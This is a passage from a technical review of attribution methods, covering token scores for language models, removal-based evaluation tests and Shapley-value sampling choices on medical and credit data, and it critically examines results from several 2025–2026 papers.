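A token that the rest of the prompt predicts with probability 0.99 can score at most 0.01, no matter how much the model relies on it. If a prompt states a date twice, both mentions may score almost zero, as duplicates do under conditional leave-one-out. This limit helps explain why Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were usually easy to guess from the rest of the prompt.

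Scores can also be negative, when another token would have made the response more likely. In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage", and part of that label had a negative score. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

The paper compares its score with two gradient methods and three perturbation methods, on six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and seven prompts. The tests included a deletion test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In most cases the score did better than the others or about as well, but seven prompts are too few to rank gradient methods against perturbation methods. The score is also slow to compute, because it requires running the model for every possible replacement of every token.

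### Second-order scores

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine gradient and perturbation scores. For each token $i$, their score is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ estimates how much attention carries from the token to the prediction. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability, using second derivatives. $I_i$ measures how far masking the token moves the predicted distribution. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both set to 0.5.

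The motivation for the curvature term is cases where gradients vanish because the function is flat. The main example is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input (0, 0), where the gradients are zero and so are the integrated gradients from (−1, −1). But the function is flat around that input, so its second derivatives are zero too and the curvature term doesn't help. The integrated gradients aren't wrong either, because the output is zero at both the baseline and the input.

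Their approximation of $S_i$ also changes only one token at a time, so it measures only second derivatives along that token's own coordinates. For the product $x_1x_2$, with each feature treated as a token, these derivatives are zero. The approximation therefore misses the interaction between the two tokens, even though one argument for using second derivatives is that they can capture interactions.

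The main test is a soft form of comprehensiveness. It blanks out part of each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model) in proportion to the token's score, rather than deleting whole tokens. The results below come from a dataset that requires the model to connect related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", across distracting sentences.

| Method | Kind | Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama-3.1 70B |
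|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 1.20 | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| ContextCite | Perturbation | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| ReAgent | Perturbation | 1.66 | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| HETA | Both | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

ContextCite fits a linear model to the outputs after random deletions, and ReAgent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. Integrated gradients did better than both on GPT-J and Phi-3 but worse than both on Qwen and Llama. The other two datasets show the same pattern, so neither gradient nor perturbation methods are consistently better on this test.

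HETA's large lead on the soft test almost disappears on an ordinary deletion test. For GPT-J on the same dataset, the average drop was 0.52 for integrated gradients, 0.54 for ContextCite, 0.57 for ReAgent and 0.60 for HETA. Integrated gradients rank last of the four on the deletion test but second on the soft test. The model, data and attribution methods are the same in both, so the ranking of gradient and perturbation methods depends on how the test removes tokens.

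Soft removal may contribute to HETA's large lead. A method with larger scores blanks out more of the input and causes a larger drop, unless one first scales all methods' scores to the same total.

Some of the other numbers need checking. Pramanik and colleagues define an alignment score as the share of attribution on the relevant text minus the share on a distracting passage. This score can't exceed 1, but they report values up to 5.10 for HETA. HETA's average soft comprehensiveness on GPT-J is 9.78 in their table of its components, but the three values in the main results average 7.77. In the same table, curvature alone scores 2.89 and masking alone 2.23, so again neither gradients nor perturbations are clearly better.

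Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, stay within the gradient family and vary which aspect of the prediction they differentiate. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden vector and $x_t$ the embedding of token $t$. Their score is the length of a projected derivative,

$$\Big\lVert u^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \Big\rVert,$$

where the direction $u$ determines what the score measures. Semantic Scope chooses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, whose length affects how confident the prediction is.

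Fisher Scope measures how far the whole distribution over words would move. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is zero at the real input and can't be lower anywhere else. Its first derivative there is therefore zero, so the smallest informative term is of second order. For a language model, that term depends on the matrix

$$F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W,$$

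where $W$ turns the hidden vector into logits and $p$ is the vector of word probabilities. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which $F$ is largest. It needs only one backward pass through the model, while HETA has to calculate second derivatives of the whole network.

If only two words were possible, with rows $w_1$ and $w_2$ in $W$, then

$$F = p_1p_2\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top,$$

and Fisher Scope would measure the gradient of the difference between the two logits, up to scale. It therefore ignores changes that raise all logits equally, which solves the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with the gradients of single logits. Semantic Scope still has that problem.

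Liu and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on two datasets, one for predicting the last word of a passage and one for translation. In tests that remove tokens, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that the choice of output matters, but the comparison didn't include perturbation methods. Changing the direction $u$ also doesn't make the altered inputs realistic, since a slightly moved embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word.

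### Whether removal tests favour removal methods

A test that removes one feature at a time favours leave-one-out by construction. If both replace the removed feature in the same way, the leave-one-out scores are exactly the drops that the test measures, so no other method can do better.

The advantage can disappear when the test removes several features in sequence. Take

$$f = 0.8\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

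at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the fill-in. Leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0.2), because either of the first two features is enough without the other. It therefore removes $x_3$ first, and the successive drops from the original output are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.47. Integrated gradients give (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and remove $x_3$ last. The drops are then 0, 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.6, so a gradient method wins a perturbation test.

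Perturbation methods also did not always outperform gradient methods in these experiments. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, ranked first in Cohen and colleagues' tests with deleted pixels. In the soft removal test, integrated gradients beat the perturbation methods ContextCite and ReAgent on two of the four language models.

Methods have a clearer advantage when they learn from the same kind of removal that the test uses. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the sets of words that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On six text-classification datasets, their search beat the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 on sufficiency. It was also the only method compared that consistently beat a random search. The search therefore optimises both measures well, but this doesn't establish that they are the right measures to use.

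*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it. Its method, AT2, scores parts of a prompt using the model's attention weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. AT2 learns how much each head should count by removing random parts of training examples and fitting the results, after which it can score a new prompt without further removals.

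AT2 matched methods that run many removals for every prompt while using far less computation, but averaging the attention weights was quite inaccurate for some models. One measure Cohen-Wang and colleagues used was the rank correlation, across random removals, between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the actual probability of the response. AT2 learned to predict this kind of effect, so its success doesn't make attention weights a good explanation in any other sense. But this is the right test for someone who wants to know which parts of a long prompt they can delete. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to delete less important context before a model answered questions, the answers improved.

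The values that replace removed features can decide a test's result even when the model and the attributions stay the same. For the duplicated temperatures, with $f = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ at (1, 1), suppose the test fills gaps with zeros. Removing $x_1$ first then gives an average drop of 6, and removing $x_2$ first gives −4.5, so the test strongly supports the scores (11, −10). If the test instead fills each gap from the other column while that column is still present, and with the average once both are missing, the average drop is 0.5 in either order, and the test can't distinguish any of the attributions.

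## Measurements on real tabular data

Real tabular data, such as loan applications and patient records, comes without known attributions. Studies on such data can show how much two sets of scores disagree, but not which of them is wrong. That disagreement should be compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same method. Most software estimates Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores.

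### Two runs of the same method

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this run-to-run variation by explaining each prediction five times with the same model and comparing all ten pairs of runs. For one applicant, a credit model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

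One of their tests included conditional sampling. They used eight features from the medical records of 392 women to predict diabetes, and explained the predictions for 79 test patients from two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of layers) and FT-Transformer (a transformer adapted to tables).

| Network | Sampling | Two runs share the same top three | Two runs differ on the top feature |
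|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Conditional | 85.7% | 5.2% |
| FT-Transformer | Marginal | 73.8% | 7.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Conditional | 82.2% | 5.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Marginal | 80.1% | 9.0% |

On average, two runs had the same top three features in 83.9% of comparisons with conditional sampling and 77.0% with marginal sampling. Both runs in each comparison used the same kind of sampling, so these figures don't measure how often marginal and conditional scores agree.

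Hwang and colleagues also warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning, because each marginal run drew its replacement values from 100 random patients, while the conditional estimator learned from all 313 training patients. When they gave marginal sampling all 313 patients in a separate test, the disagreement between runs rounded to zero. The marginal runs in the table therefore probably disagreed because they used too few patients, not because they ignored dependence.

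The variation was larger on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. With FT-Transformer and 100 random background rows, the top feature differed between two marginal runs in 42.9% of comparisons. The top three features differed in 49% of comparisons, falling to 19% with 1,600 background rows. The scores changed little, but small changes can reorder features with nearly equal scores. Anyone who runs each kind of sampling once and counts the changed rankings will mistake some of this noise for an effect of dependence.

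Changing the replacement values altered the rankings more than rerunning the method did. One shortcut sorts the training rows into 100 clusters and uses one typical row from each, which need not match any real borrower. Hwang and colleagues tested this shortcut on a decision tree trained on the same credit data. The top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for 100 randomly chosen rows. Repeated runs with the typical rows still agreed closely with each other, which shows that consistent scores can depend heavily on the replacement values. Both calculations ignore the known features when filling gaps, so this is not a comparison of marginal with conditional sampling.

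### Marginal against conditional scores in medicine

El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, compared ordinary SHAP with a method that fills gaps from a normal distribution fitted to the data. They explained XGBoost models trained on 768 diabetes records and 303 heart disease records. Glucose, age and body mass index led the diabetes rankings under every method, though the charts show Corr-SHAP giving more credit to insulin and to a score for family history of diabetes. The heart disease results were similar.

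They measure the size of the change by the median ratio of Corr-SHAP scores to Kernel SHAP scores, which was 1.0000 on both medical datasets and on two simulated ones. Large increases and decreases can balance to give this median, but four such exact results are surprising. The strongest correlation they list for the diabetes data is 0.54, between age and number of pregnancies. For the function $x_1 + x_2$ with standard normal features and that correlation, the median ratio of conditional to marginal Shapley values would be 1.12. A ratio of 1.0000 may mean that many of the scores were identical under both methods.

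Corr-SHAP's default setting also replaces each missing value with its expected value instead of random draws, which can be badly wrong for trees. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when $x_2$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If $x_1 = 1$ and the correlation is 0.9, the expected value of $x_2$ is 0.9, so the tree outputs 0. Random draws of $x_2$ would exceed 1 in 41% of cases, so the correct conditional expectation of the tree's output is 0.41.

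Missing values may add false dependence between features. The usual copy of the same diabetes dataset stores missing readings as zeros. If those zeros stay in, two measurements that are often missing together will look correlated even if they are unrelated in patients. Hwang and colleagues removed records with missing values, which left 392 of the 768.

Time adds another source of dependence, because a patient's reading at one visit helps predict the next. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied this in 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, using two neural networks that predict survival from repeated visits. They scored each measurement separately for each period. Their conditional estimator uses a linear formula to predict each reading from the previous period's data, then adds random noise.

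For one of the networks, Dynamic-DeepHit, marginal sampling assigned almost all the importance to the last period, while conditional sampling gave more to earlier ones. A doctor's conclusion about whether the network uses a patient's history could therefore depend on the sampling method. Anokhina and colleagues show the difference in heat maps but give no figures for its size.

The conditional scores don't prove that the network uses the history. An early albumin reading can receive credit just because it predicts a later one, as the unused feature did for $f = x_1$. Dynamic-DeepHit also passes the latest measurements directly to the layers that predict survival, alongside a summary of earlier visits, so it is plausible that the network relies heavily on the last visit.

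The conditional estimator may also be inaccurate for this network, Dynamic-DeepHit. Anokhina and colleagues compared both estimators with conditional scores calculated from the true distributions of simulated patients. The conditional estimator's typical error was 0.027, about the same as random noise, while the marginal estimator's was 0.013. For the other network, DySurv, the conditional estimator was more accurate, with an error of 0.003 against the marginal estimator's 0.006.

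A removal test on the liver patients couldn't show which kind of sampling ranked the measurements better. For Dynamic-DeepHit, removing the highest-ranked measurements changed the prediction by 0.067 on average under both kinds of sampling, compared with 0.038 for a random ranking. The test removed correlated measurements in groups. Readings of the same measurement from different visits probably often fell in one group, which would hide any disagreement about which visit mattered. The test also replaced the removed values by marginal sampling, which Anokhina and colleagues acknowledge favours marginal scores.

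### The genes' share of a cancer prediction

The largest shift with clear numbers comes from *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), in which the sampling stayed the same. The researchers used age, gender, tumour stage, the side of the bowel with the tumour and the activity of 500 genes to predict how long 845 people with colorectal cancer would go without a relapse.

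They measured accuracy with the C-index, roughly the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by how soon they relapse. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best model, a random forest adapted to this mixture of data, reached 0.754 on 169 test patients. They asked how much of this 0.254 gain over guessing was due to the genes.

| Measure | Genes | Share of the gain | Tumour stage | Share of the gain |
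|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the genes and retrain | 0.023 | 9% | – | – |
| Ordinary conditional Shapley values | 0.130 | 51% | 0.091 | 36% |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.173 | 68% | 0.062 | 24% |

Removing the genes has little effect because tumour stage and the other clinical features carry much of the same information. Ordinary Shapley values divide the credit for this shared information between the genes and the clinical features. The asymmetric version allows only orders in which the genes come before tumour stage, so it assigns the genes the credit for information that the two share.

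This imposed order accounts for all of the increase from 51% to 68%. Van de Wiel and colleagues used conditional sampling for both versions and argue that marginal sampling makes little sense once one considers the direction of dependence. They found a similar shift in two other models.

The order also changed which features passed a significance test. The genetic features included two summaries of gene activity: an established classification of tumours into four types and a prediction of tumour stage made from the genes. Together, the summaries had a p-value of 0.10 with ordinary Shapley values and 0.007 with asymmetric ones, while the p-value for gender rose from 0.045 to 0.16. At the usual threshold of 0.05, switching to asymmetric values therefore made the summaries significant and gender non-significant.

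About half of the genes' gain in credit went to the predicted tumour stage. This is a feature that van de Wiel and colleagues had built to capture the information about stage contained in the genes, so an order that puts genes before stage gives it more credit. The individual activity levels of the 500 genes gained only 0.006.

The result also depends on the assumption that gene activity comes before tumour stage. That is reasonable for an inherited mutation, but gene activity in a tumour may change as the cancer advances. If it does, some of the shared information should be credited to stage instead. van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the scores as causal effects without further assumptions.

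### Fog forecasts and missing gradient comparisons

Krell and co-workers found that explanations of FogNet, a weather forecasting model, reversed when the size of the feature groups changed. Because the reversals didn't come from changing how missing features were filled in, they don't measure the difference between marginal and conditional sampling. FogNet's weather grids also contain far more local dependence than a table of bank customers.

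Few studies seem to compare gradient methods with either kind of sampling on real tables. Hwang, El Hamdi, Anokhina, van de Wiel and their colleagues all left gradient methods out. One reason is that many of the models are built from decision trees. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient scores are uninformative.

That reason doesn't apply to the neural networks that predicted diabetes, credit risk and survival. Bilodeau and colleagues included gradients in their tests on tabular data, but they did not measure how the scores change with feature dependence. Real tables therefore provide little evidence on whether dependence skews gradient or perturbation scores more.

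### What people made of eight versions

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of replacement values matters to people who use the scores. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets: two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. The published data contain 3,735 reviews.

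Participants saw the model's risk score and, in most cases, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was risky, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The experiment randomly varied which of eight versions of the Shapley value they saw, and participants didn't know which one it was. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison.

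In the table, the deletion test measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed, and the insertion test puts them back. A clarity value of 1.52 means the odds of a "clear" rating were 52% higher than average. The confidence values compare the odds of higher confidence with the odds when no explanation was given.

| Replacement values | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence |
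|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform over a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal sampling, whole rows | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Cases altered to change the decision | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
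| Cases with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The zero baseline did best on deletion, while the baseline using cases with selected outputs did best on insertion and concentrated importance on the fewest features. But participants found these two versions the most confusing. Across individual cases, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

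Participants found the explanations clearest when the calculation drew each missing feature separately, which removes all dependence between them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that scores may be easier to follow when they describe only the model than when they also reflect relations in the data. They didn't test this idea, and it doesn't fit all their results. Zero and uniform replacement values also ignore dependence, but participants rated both as confusing.

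The version's lead over its closest rivals is also uncertain. Its scores differ from those of ordinary marginal sampling only if the model combines features, as in the earlier product example. Its lead over conditional sampling, 1.52 against 1.23, could be due to chance, since the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, assuming the two estimates are independent.

Conditional sampling was also at a disadvantage because its Shapley values were estimated less accurately. To make all eight versions equally fast, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The predicted top feature matched a slower reference calculation in 82% of cases when each feature was drawn separately, but in only 63% with conditional sampling. Some of the conditional explanations that participants rated therefore had the wrong top feature, judged by the reference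 calculation for conditional sampling.

No version reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions. With conditional sampling, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those without an explanation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. Conditional explanations had a clearer effect on confidence, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that people will rely too heavily on a model because its explanations make them feel surer.
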